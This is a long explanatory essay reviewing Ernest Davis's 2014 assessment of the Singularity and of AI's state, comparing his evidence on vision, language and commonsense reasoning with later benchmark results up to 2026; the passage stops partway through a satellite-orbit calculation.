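# Ernest Davis's 2014 assessment of the Singularity and the state of AI, compared with what followed

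## What did Davis argue in 2014, and which forecasts was he answering?

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee or control. Predictions of it go back to the 1960s, and several give a date. In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Ernest Davis (2013) assessed how well the computers of the day could see, understand language and reason about ordinary situations. He found them far below people at most of these tasks and concluded that superhuman general intelligence was "not imminent". *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), published the essay in October 2014. The quotations below follow the preprint on his university's website, dated 13 October 2013.

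Davis had taught computer science at New York University since 1983. He specializes in automated commonsense reasoning, which means getting a program to draw the conclusions about everyday situations that any adult draws without effort. The work is slow, and his 2008 study of how to reason formally about pouring liquids filled 39 pages of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, with an 18-page appendix online. Davis named his own specialty as one of the hardest obstacles in AI. Few people knew the field's record better, though a specialist may also overrate the obstacle he has spent his career on.

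Davis wrote the essay by invitation. Espen Andersen (2014) wrote in *ACM Ubiquity's Singularity Symposium* that he had failed to get a "clear and concise explanation" of whether or when a Singularity would come, so he asked a number of people for their perspectives. Other contributors wrote about human enhancement, exponential technology and the possibility of an "unintelligent" Singularity. Davis reported that his first reaction to the invitation was "I fervently pray that I don't live to see it." He then put his preferences aside and wrote mainly about the state of AI, the one aspect on which he claimed any expertise. His essay partly addressed when a Singularity might come but said very little about whether it would.

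### The forecasts in circulation

Most talk of a Singularity relies on a mechanism described by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

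In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) split Good's reasoning into three steps. First, there will be human-level AI. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that there will be superintelligence, a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a war or a deliberate ban. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put its chance before 2100 at over one half. Almost all of Davis's evidence concerns the first step.

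Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the Singularity in a 1983 opinion article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and listed four routes to the Singularity: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological enhancement. He added that it might not happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, because hardware progress could then level off long before machines matched the brain.

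The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the idea to a wide public in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and put the Singularity at about 2045. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed his arithmetic. In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world spends 10¹² dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines add

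(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second,

which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ on its own. Each year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of all those brains, and there he placed the Singularity. AI Impacts objected that nothing marks out a factor of a billion as the turning point. Kurzweil conceded that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and looked to neuroscience for the software. According to MIT Libraries (2011), he expected researchers to have reverse-engineered the human brain by 2029. By the same year he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

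Academic opinion was more spread out. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 30 years. These were the median answers:

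| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
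| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The overall figure of 2040 is skewed early. People who had attended conferences on general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 replies and were the most optimistic group. Müller and Bostrom also excluded from their averages anyone who answered "never", as 16.5 per cent did when asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90 per cent. The most-cited authors sent only 29 replies, but their figure of 2050 is probably a better guide to mainstream opinion.

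*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), published five months before Davis's essay, gave reason to distrust all such dates. It reported that past forecasts of when AI would arrive did not converge, and that experts' forecasts did not visibly differ from everyone else's.

Davis answered none of these forecasters by name. Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and the polls appear neither in his text nor among his ten references, and he disputed no particular date. He wrote only that "there are those who disagree". Elsewhere he did take on a named opponent. In a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* he rejected several claims that he attributed to Bostrom, some of which, according to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, went beyond what Bostrom had written. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the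 risks of advanced AI.)

Davis disagreed with the dated forecasts less than the tone of his essay suggests. The only time frame he mentioned was the "next couple of decades", which runs from 2013 to about 2033. Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 date fall within that period, but Kurzweil's 2045 date and the poll medians of 2040 and 2050 come after it. A typical poll respondent could have agreed with Davis that superhuman intelligence was not imminent without changing any answers.

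### The argument

Davis began by defining artificial intelligence as the study of getting computers to carry out cognitive tasks that people do easily, often without conscious thought, but that are extremely hard to program. His main examples were vision, natural language understanding and "real-world reasoning", his term for using background knowledge to draw conclusions about physical, scientific and everyday situations. He conceded that the definition is "inherently unfair to the computers" because it selects the problems they are bad at, just as bees would think little of human intelligence if they rated it by skill at finding pollen. His first reply was that these abilities "would certainly be an asset" to a superintelligent computer, whether or not it needed them, so how well computers performed in these areas in 2013 was at least somewhat relevant.

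Davis then gave a fairly generous list of what already worked. Text-recognition software made very few errors on good printed text, and cash machines read handwritten cheques. Dictation systems had error rates of 1 to 5 per cent in favourable conditions. Computers matched or outperformed human experts at some technical image analysis, including medical work. Google Translate's output was usually good enough to be useful, "though usually with some rather strange-looking errors".

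He contrasted this with results from papers at leading conferences in 2010 and 2011, on narrow tasks that people do with nearly perfect accuracy. One program identified the category of bird in a picture with a precision of about 40 per cent. He thought that attempting an open-ended task, such as watching a film and answering questions about it, "would not even be plausible as a project". The papers were at least three years old when *Ubiquity* published the essay, so his "state of the art" describes the start of the decade better than it describes 2014.

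Low scores alone are weak evidence about future performance, since a field may be improving quickly from a poor start. But Davis also claimed that success rates on such tasks generally level off, "often well below 100%", and that progress after that is extremely slow. At that stage, he wrote, a 3 per cent improvement takes months of labour, half a dozen new machine-learning techniques, a vast new data set and immense computing resources. He called an improvement of 5 per cent "remarkable" and one of 10 per cent "spectacular". These are relative gains, since his example of a 3 per cent improvement is a rise from 60 to 62 per cent accuracy. A "spectacular" improvement from 60 per cent would therefore reach only 66 per cent.

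Much of his pessimism rests on this claim, but he gave little support for it. He reported results from one paper per task, with no series of scores over the years to show progress slowing, and cited no study of plateaus. He relied on his colleagues' experience, writing that this was "simply the acknowledged state of art" and that anyone doing research in the field took it as given. That is decent evidence of what researchers had experienced, but weaker evidence about whether the levelling-off was due to the tasks themselves or to the methods then in use.

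Davis then turned to real-world reasoning, where he thought the state of AI was much worse. People can immediately say whether a bottle or a pitcher is bigger if they are told that milk poured from the bottle made the pitcher overflow. Davis knew of no program that could answer this question or a "myriad" of similar ones. More than fifty years of research on commonsense reasoning had brought "only very limited progress".

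Davis argued that this weakness affected both vision and language programs because the two tasks depend on the same knowledge. To work out what "it" refers to in a sentence about pouring milk, a reader has to know how pouring works. In a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen, a viewer recognises what looks like a flat metal plate as a sink because it sits in a counter beneath a tap, and assumes there is a table under the yellow tablecloth. Successful language programs, including web search engines, relied on matching words and short phrases. Davis gave the example of IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He found its makers' insight that a machine could win this way remarkable, but said their techniques did not extend to understanding text in a broader sense. He argued that programs could succeed in sophisticated tasks "only" to the extent that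 they could avoid real-world reasoning.

That is a strong claim about what the tasks require, but it leaves open how a program might meet the requirement. Researchers in Davis's tradition wrote commonsense knowledge down in formal logic, piece by piece. With that approach, they have to solve reasoning before language can benefit. His argument also allows the reverse order, in which a program trained to do well at language learns some of the knowledge in the process.

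Davis's last step was to connect these abilities to the Singularity. Most visions of a Singularity involve mastery of science and technology, and Davis thought this mastery requires some humanlike understanding of the real world, although he discussed, "much more conjecturally", whether machines might achieve it another way. If machines need this understanding and have almost none of it, then superhuman general intelligence is not close.

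### The forecast and its hedges

Davis was far more guarded about the future of AI than about its state at the time. He wrote that the present does not give very good information about the future, "but it is ...".

Davis's one real prediction is conditional. He thought it "very unlikely that any combination of computing power, 'Big Data', and incremental advances" in existing techniques would bring radical change unless conceptual breakthroughs transformed the field. Armstrong and colleagues count conditional statements as predictions if some outcome could falsify them. Davis's qualifies, but it is hard to test because he did not say what separates a conceptual breakthrough from an incremental advance, or how much change is radical. A defender could protect the forecast from almost any outcome by calling whatever worked a breakthrough, even if a critic would attribute the same result to more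 computing power and data and count the forecast as wrong.

About the breakthroughs themselves Davis professed plain ignorance: "I do not see any way to guess at the likelihood of that." This matters more than it may seem to. Write *B* for a conceptual breakthrough within the period and *R* for radical change. Then

P(R) = P(B) × P(R given B) + P(not B) × P(R given not B).

Davis predicted that radical change was unlikely without a breakthrough. He allowed that breakthroughs could lead to "breathtaking advances", so the chance of radical change given a breakthrough may be sizeable, but he declined to estimate how likely a breakthrough was. This leaves the overall chance of radical change nearly as uncertain as the chance of a breakthrough. He called human-level AI very unlikely only on the condition that no breakthrough occurs.

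Davis saw "little justification" for believing that the limits would outlast the next couple of decades, and "even less justification" for believing that researchers would overcome them in that time. This leans towards the limits lasting, but he was comparing the support for two beliefs and gave no probability for either. He acknowledged that his opinion was debatable and that there were arguments on either side, but with so much unknown, he did not think the debate would be useful.

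Davis called the attempt to reach human-level abilities, and above all to automate a large part of real-world reasoning, a "high-risk, high-payoff undertaking, comparable to SETI or fusion reactors". SETI, the search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, and fusion research were both long efforts that had not yet delivered what their backers hoped for, but that serious people still thought worth funding. Davis was describing human-level ability at seeing, reading and everyday reasoning, which is much less than the superintelligence that Good and Vinge had in mind.

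## What became of the vision and language tasks he used as evidence?

Davis illustrated the state of AI with four results from conference papers of 2010 and 2011. The tasks were recognising birds in pictures, finding images that match a short phrase, working out which phrases in a text refer to the same thing, and extracting events from news articles. Programs have since become far better at the first three. They have also improved at event extraction, but scores on the test Davis cited are still low. Davis gave no measured human scores for any of the four tasks.

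### Birds and phrases

Farrell et al. (2011), in *Birdlets*, built a program that finds the main parts of a bird in a photograph and uses their appearance to identify the kind of bird. Davis put its precision at about 50 per cent for the parts and 40 per cent for the kind. He gave duck, heron and owl as examples of kinds, but the test covered 14 species, which are harder to tell apart.

Researchers now mostly use CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. As early as 2014, the year *Ubiquity* published Davis's essay, *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets* described a neural network that "approaches expert human performance". In *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation*, Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler (2026) reported a network that assigned 92.8 per cent of photographs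 to the right species, the highest score in a comparison with 13 earlier methods. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 40 per cent, which was a precision over 14 species. But choosing among 200 species is harder, and few people could do it without a field guide.

Part of that score came from training with written descriptions. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained two networks together. The "teacher" received each photograph with a written description of the bird, while the "student" received only the photograph and learned to reproduce the teacher's answers and the weight the teacher gave to different parts of the picture. A standard network of the same design, trained without descriptions, scored 90.3 per cent. Davis had argued that vision and language draw on the same knowledge, and this result modestly supports that view.

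General-purpose models have done worse on the details of a bird. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an already old Google model, on the appearance of birds' parts in the CUB photographs. The model gave the right colour 47 per cent of the time on average, and only 29 per cent for wings. The 2011 program had to find the wing, not describe it, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones either.

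*Recognition Using Visual Phrases* (Sadeghi and Farhadi, 2011) describes the phrase-matching program. Sadeghi and Farhadi trained detectors for 17 descriptions, such as "person riding bicycle", with at most 50 positive examples each. Davis quoted the program's precision at 50 per cent recall, which is the share of its matches that are correct when it has accepted enough of them, strongest first, to find half the true cases. Precision was 100 per cent for "horse and rider jumping" and less than 5 per cent for "person lying on sofa".

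The same method gave both results because jumping horses with riders look much alike, whereas people lie on sofas in many positions. The test was also harder than Davis's summary suggests. Each test set held about 50 matching pictures among 200, so picking whole pictures at random would have given a precision of about 25 per cent. The program could score lower because it also had to draw a box around the right part of the picture.

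Later systems accept free descriptions instead of a fixed list. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a network called CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text. Given captions from a collection it had not trained on, CLIP ranked the right photograph first out of 1,000 in 68.7 per cent of cases. The measure and pictures are different, and models have improved since, but no system of 2011 could have done this task with any success.

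### Coreference and events

A program for coreference resolution has to work out, for example, that "the minister", "she" and "Ms Jones" in a news report are the same person. Davis gave a range for one such program, from 82 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision down to 40 per cent recall and 50 per cent precision. The F-score combines recall *R* and precision *P* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), which makes his range about 86 down to 44.

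These figures overstate what the program could do, so Davis's case was stronger here than he made it. They come from runs in which its makers told it which phrases refer back to something earlier, which it would normally have to work out itself. Without that help, its recall in the weakest category, phrases like "a lawyer" in broadcast news, was 20 per cent and its precision 45 per cent.

Since 2012 most researchers have used a different collection of texts, OntoNotes, and scored systems by the average of three F-scores. On that test, *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) reported 67.2 for a single model. *CorefQA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported 83.1, and *Coreference Resolution through a seq2seq Transition-Based System* (Bohnet, Alberti and Collins, 2023) reported 83.3.

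Event extraction is the task that best fits Davis's pessimism. In the sentence "Bob Cole was killed in France today", a program has to mark "killed" as the trigger of an event of the type Die, and label the arguments "Bob Cole" and "France" with the roles Victim and Place. The test, ACE 2005, has 33 event types. Davis's scores of 56.9 for triggers, 43.8 for arguments and 39.0 for roles come from Liao and Grishman (2011), in *Can Document Selection Help Semi-supervised Learning?* They had only 83 annotated articles to train on and 20 to test on, so they added the program's highest-confidence findings to its training data. This barely helped with ordinary news articles. It worked better when they retrieved articles on the same topics as the training texts and assumed that a word or a person plays the same part throughout a cluster of those articles. If the program labeled Iraq as the attacker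 with high confidence in one sentence, it could apply that label in a less clear one.

Nine years later, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2020) reported scores of 74.7 for triggers and 56.8 for roles in *A Joint Neural Model for Information Extraction with Global Features*, using a different split of the same corpus. That is a large gain, but the role score is still far below anything Davis would have called human-level. When Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tried five large language models on a range of event-extraction tests in *TextEE*, all five struggled.

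Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring. Under the usual rules, an answer counts as correct only if it marks exactly the same words as the answer key. *Beyond Exact Match* (2024) rescored systems by meaning, with the language model GPT-4o as judge, and found that exact matching had "significantly underestimated" both older systems and language models. Huang and colleagues also showed that three popular ways of preparing the ACE data yield 22, 35 or 36 kinds of role, and that differences in preparation alone can shift an F-score by more than four points.

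Li, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* that, outside the benchmark, many users now skip specialised systems and ask a general model for the events. They still list invented details and weak links between events across long texts among the problems. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), seven models extracted every event correctly from documents with up to 1,000 events each. That test used only five documents of each length, and its events were probably much easier to spot than those in ACE, since gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, did as well as the newest models. In July 2026, Wang, Zhang and Yu were still tuning language models specially for ACE (*PlanE*).

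### Do success rates level off?

One of Davis's four examples fits badly with his plateau claim, which counts a relative gain of 10 per cent as "spectacular". Liao and Grishman's method raised the trigger score from 54.1 to 56.9, a gain of only 5 per cent, but it raised the argument score by 12 per cent and the role score by 10 per cent. The last two gains meet Davis's standard for "spectacular", although the method was tested on only 20 articles.

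Much stronger evidence against him came from the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed for each photograph. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning entry, which had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. In Davis's terms, accuracy rose from 73.8 to 84.7 per cent, a relative gain of 15 per cent. The winning entry used some extra training images, but without them the error rate was still 16.4 per cent. The data set was vast, as Davis said such gains required, but the computing was modest. Each network trained for five or six days on two video-game graphics cards.

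Davis does not mention this result, even though the preprint is dated a year after the contest. He had probably gathered his evidence earlier. His latest dated reference is from July 2012, and a bibliographic record lists a 2012 version of the essay with the same abstract. If so, he finished his survey of computer vision a few months before the field changed and did not revise it in the two years before *Ubiquity* published it.

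Relative gains on several of the tests look like this:

| Test | Comparison | Scores | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005, event arguments | Baseline and new method, 2011 | 39.2 to 43.8 | 12% |
| ImageNet | Runner-up and winner, 2012 | 73.8 to 84.7 | 15% |
| OntoNotes, coreference | 2017 to 2020 | 67.2 to 83.1 | 24% |
| OntoNotes, coreference | 2020 to 2023 | 83.1 to 83.3 | 0.2% |
| CUB-200-2011, bird species | 2022 to 2026 | 91.9 to 92.8 | 1% |

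The 2022 bird score comes from a comparison of methods in *H3Former* (2025). Accuracy above about 91 per cent cannot improve by a relative 10 per cent, because that would take it past 100 per cent. Progress was still slow when measured by error rate, which fell from 8.1 to 7.2 per cent in four years.

So plateaus are real, and Davis accurately described what it is like to work on one. But he was wrong to treat the level at which progress stalls as a measure of how hard the task is. Coreference scores levelled off again after 2020, but far above their level three years earlier, because researchers had changed the method. That change may or may not count as the conceptual breakthrough his forecast allowed for.

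### Films, stories and a kitchen

Davis was bolder about open-ended tasks such as answering questions about a film or a short story. He dismissed them as projects and wrote that "there would be no meaningful way to measure the degree of success". That claim was out of date almost at once. In October 2013, the month on his preprint, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) presented *MCTest*, a set of 660 short stories simple enough for a young child. They solved the measurement problem by making the questions multiple-choice. Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2016) did the same for films in *MovieQA*, which has 14,944 questions about 408 films.

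Early programs did poorly on such tests, but large models later did well. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) asks 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, some of them an hour long. In May 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model scored 84.8 per cent. Models had more trouble with whole novels. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested them on recent novels, chosen so that a model could not rely on what others had written about the plot. The models judged pairs of nearly identical claims about each book, one true and one false. The best model, GPT-4o, judged both claims correctly in 55.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

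GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a narrower test from November 2026 suggests how much models have improved at keeping track of a long text. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each found the correct final state for all five documents of 1,000 events without outside help. Two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, got none right. Following a long record exactly is only part of understanding a novel, and a multiple-choice score does not show that a model could explain the horse's head in *The Godfather*, one of the scenes Davis had in mind.

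His photograph of Julia Child's kitchen shows what such an explanation requires. Many objects in it are too small or too well hidden to identify on their own. Viewers recognise the far chair because its top matches the chair on the near side of the table. They also infer things the photograph doesn't show, such as the hooks that hold up the scissors and a hot-water knob behind the dish rack. They can tell that the drawers slide straight out and that the cupboard doors swing on hinges they cannot see.

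Modern image networks are well suited to the first of these inferences. A vision transformer, the type of network that Venkataramanan and colleagues used, divides a picture into patches and uses all of them to compute its representation of each one. It can therefore classify a grey rectangle as a sink when there is a tap above it, and as something else when the rectangle is on a wall. Inferring hidden knobs and hinges requires more than this, because no patch contains them. Testing a current model on the photograph itself would reveal little, since the photograph has been on Wikipedia for years and is probably in the training data.

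### Drawing an object and knowing its parts

Davis's own later experiments on vision mostly concern making pictures. DALL-E 2, a system from OpenAI that generates images from a written description, appeared in April 2022. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave it 14 deliberately difficult descriptions. For five of them, at least one image in ten fully met the request. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of deep learning, and Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist.)

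The system did much worse when a description specified the parts of an object. Davis (2022), in *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*, asked for things like a rabbit with four ears and an airplane with eagles' wings. Only a table with a glass top and wooden legs came out right, in two of four images. Marcus and Davis (2024), in *Don’t Ride This Bike!*, repeated the test with ChatGPT and added prompts Marcus had used in 2022, for a total of 17. They allowed three attempts at each prompt and told ChatGPT what was wrong after every failure. It still failed on 13, and they judged it "slightly improved" after two years. They thought relating language to the visual world might need "altogether new approaches to learning language".

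Eight months later, Davis (2025) reran the 17 prompts in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* and found ChatGPT "very substantially improved", with only four failures. He counted 11 failures in the earlier round, while the joint article reports 13, but the improvement is large either way. The test is still small, Davis set, coached and marked it himself, and the prompts had been public for almost three years. ChatGPT also failed the one new prompt, a bicycle with both pedals visible. Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, describes a similar lapse in a later OpenAI system, which removed the wrong leg from a spider.

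None of this measures how well a machine recognises what is in a picture, which was the subject of Davis's essay. A model may state a fact about an object correctly and still fail to show it in a drawing. When Davis asked for a coffee cup with many holes, ChatGPT drew a full cup whose contents would have leaked out. After he objected, it correctly explained why such a cup could not hold coffee and offered to add a solid inner liner. Davis accepted, but the next picture had no visible liner.

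## Can machines now do the real-world reasoning he thought hardest?

Davis thought machines were further from real-world reasoning than from most of vision or language. The best models of late 2026 are very good at it when the question and answer are in words or numbers, but much less reliable when they have to handle physical objects.

### The six questions

Davis illustrated the problem with six questions, three about astronomy and three about milk, and left the answers to the reader.

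| Question | Answer | What a reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| When is the next sunrise over the crater Aristarchus? | It depends on the date. The Sun rises there every 29.5 days, about four days after the Moon's first quarter. | Aristarchus is on the Moon, and the Sun rises on the Moon too. |
| To an astronomer near Polaris, which is brighter, the Sun or Sirius? | Sirius, about 25 times | Sirius gives off far more light, and the two are almost equally far from Polaris. |
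| Is there ever a lunar eclipse one day and a solar eclipse the next? | No | The two kinds of eclipse need opposite phases of the Moon. |
| I can see through a milk bottle. Is it full or empty? | Empty | Milk is opaque. |
| I poured the milk from a bottle into a pitcher, which overflowed. Which is bigger? | The bottle | Pouring does not change the volume of a liquid. The pitcher was presumably empty at the start. |
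| There may be bleach in my milk. Can I drink it if I avoid swallowing the bleach? | No | The two liquids mix, and bleach is poisonous. |

The eclipse question takes the most working out. In a lunar eclipse the Earth is between the Sun and the Moon, and its shadow falls on the Moon. This can happen only at full moon, when the Moon is 180° from the Sun in the sky. In a solar eclipse the Moon is between the Earth and the Sun, which can happen only at new moon, when the angle is close to zero. The Moon goes through all its phases in about 29.5 days, so it moves relative to the Sun by

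360° ÷ 29.5 ≈ 12.2° per day.

After a lunar eclipse, the moon takes about 180 ÷ 12.2 ≈ 14.8 days to reach the position for a solar eclipse. People who know that full moon and new moon are about two weeks apart can skip the arithmetic.

Davis noted that Wolfram Alpha, which answers factual questions by calculating from a large store of data, took only seconds to give the distance between Jupiter and Mars on 16 July 1604. For his own astronomy questions, it could only list facts about Aristarchus, Polaris and Sirius. Its database contained the necessary formulas, but it could not work out which ones to combine, because nothing in it represented the facts that the Sun rises on the Moon and is visible from other stars. Davis guessed that its makers could add the first two types of question in a few hours, but he expected an endless supply of other simple questions to remain. The eclipse question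 was harder to add because it covers all times, and a calculation for one date cannot settle it.

There may be no published score for any system on these exact six questions. Davis did not use them in his later tests, so the evidence that machines can answer them is indirect. Even a perfect score would mean little now, because most large models were probably trained on both the essay and the kitchen photograph.

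### Winograd schemas

Researchers did test many systems on questions much like the one about the pitcher. Davis's essay gives the example "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full." "It" refers to the cup, but if "full" is changed to "empty", "it" refers to the bottle. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about pouring. Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

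*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the history of these schemas as a test for machines. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern published a fuller version. Davis had written most of the schemas in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing about three in that time.

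The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule, such as always picking the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both versions, so it is right half the time. The writers also tried to exclude pairs that simple word associations could settle. For example, they would exclude a sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

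At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1 per cent, a relative gain of 24 per cent in six months. This was well beyond what Davis had called "spectacular". The successful systems were neural networks trained on large amounts of text and then on similar pronoun problems, without being given written rules about pouring.

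In *What has surprised me in computer technology*, Davis (2022) admitted that he had been "way overconfident". He had been "loudly assuring everyone" that the challenge was safe until language researchers "repented and turned to knowledge-based methods". He jumped out of his seat when Kocijan emailed him the result.

The meaning of the result is less clear. Davis had argued that the milk sentence requires knowledge of pouring because it offers no other clue. If he was right, the networks had learned some of that knowledge from text. Otherwise, the sentences contained clues that their writers had missed. Kocijan and colleagues lean towards the second view. They conclude that solving the schemas "is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning", and admit that it is hard to check whether a schema is free of telltale word associations, since that depends on which texts one counts.

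The test's makers decided it was a poor one after machines had passed it, which is a fair reason for suspicion, but the objection had been raised years earlier. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. The result still has some value. Davis called Kocijan's score the breakthrough because it established that language models could do better than chance.

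### Davis's tests of language models

In the summer of 2023, Davis and Scott Aaronson wrote 105 problems to test OpenAI's GPT-4 (Davis and Aaronson, 2023, *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*). GPT-4 worked with either Wolfram Alpha or a plug-in that let it write and run Python programs. Davis wrote 32 problems with numerical answers and 53 questions that need no calculation, and Aaronson wrote another 20 numerical problems. They marked all the answers by hand.

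A year later Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same problems to o1-preview, one of the first OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. The scores were:

| System | Davis's numerical problems (32) | No calculation needed (53) | Aaronson's numerical problems (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | 8.25 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
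| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | 10 | 34.2 | 13.8 |
| o1-preview, 2024 | 24 | 48 | 18 |

Random guessing would have scored 22.6 on the 53 questions without calculation, so GPT-4 did only modestly better than that.

GPT-4 could in principle turn an ordinary question into the right calculation, which Wolfram Alpha could not do in 2013, but it often failed to. On one problem it unsuccessfully queried Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then stopped, although GPT-4 could give that date without any help. Both versions also answered that two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan could not live 100 miles apart. They can, because the lake is about 300 miles long.

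The questions most similar to the original eclipse question were eight about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse, each with eight possible answers. GPT-4 got two right with Wolfram Alpha and three with Code Interpreter. Davis found that o1-preview answered correctly for an astronaut on the side of the Moon that faces the Earth, but then gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side, where the Moon blocks the view of the Earth.

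Davis's totals for o1-preview are slightly imprecise. He described errors in the model's answers to two more numerical problems, one about a pendulum and one about a bank account, but did not count them as wrong. Strict marking would lower the numerical score from 24 to 22. In the second set he listed six wrong answers but counted five, and his discussion suggests that five is correct. He also tried only three of the twelve questions about whether a sequence of cities runs clockwise, and gave the model credit for the rest because it had found a formula that works for all of them. Even allowing for these problems, the improvement over 14 months was very large.

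By then the problems had been online for a year, though Davis doubted that this had helped much. In June 2025 he tested three versions of ChatGPT on 20 mathematics problems, 17 of them new. Davis (2025), in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, reported that the best version, o4-mini-high with web search, scored about 83 per cent. Without web search it scored 65 per cent, and o3 scored between 68 and 78 per cent, depending on partial credit. Davis guessed that a capable mathematics student would score 80 to 90 per cent, but he had tried the problems only on himself. He described himself as a "notorious AI-skeptic" who had done his best to confuse the models, and concluded that assembling a large collection of such problems that the best model got wrong would be laborious.

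The failure that struck him most was on a problem about where two lines cross. One shape lies on the left of a page and another on the right. The first line cuts both shapes in half. The second has a third of the left shape below it and three quarters of the right shape. It therefore runs lower through the left shape than the first line does and higher through the right one, so the lines must cross somewhere between the outer edges of the two shapes. All three versions answered that the lines could cross anywhere, an error that a rough sketch would have revealed.

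### The satellite problem

Every system in all three tests failed the same problem. A satellite in a circular orbit passes over both poles and goes round the Earth every 14 hours 40 minutes. At 1:00 PM it is heading south, directly above the point 40° N, 10° W. Davis asked when and at what longitude it would next cross the plane of the 40° N parallel.

The plane is a flat slice through the Earth, parallel to the equator and extended into space. A satellite directly above 40° N is far north of that slice, because "directly above" means further out along a line from the Earth's centre, and this line slopes northwards.

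- An orbit of that period is 24,042 km above the ground. The Earth's radius is 6,378 km, so the satellite is 30,420 km from the centre.
- The slice is 6,378 × sin 40° ≈ 4,100 km north of the plane of the equator. At 1:00 PM the satellite is 30,420 × sin 40° ≈ 19,550 km north of it.
- The satellite reaches the slice when its angle from the equator, *θ*, satisfies 30,420 × sin *θ* = 4,100. This gives *θ* ≈ 7.7°.
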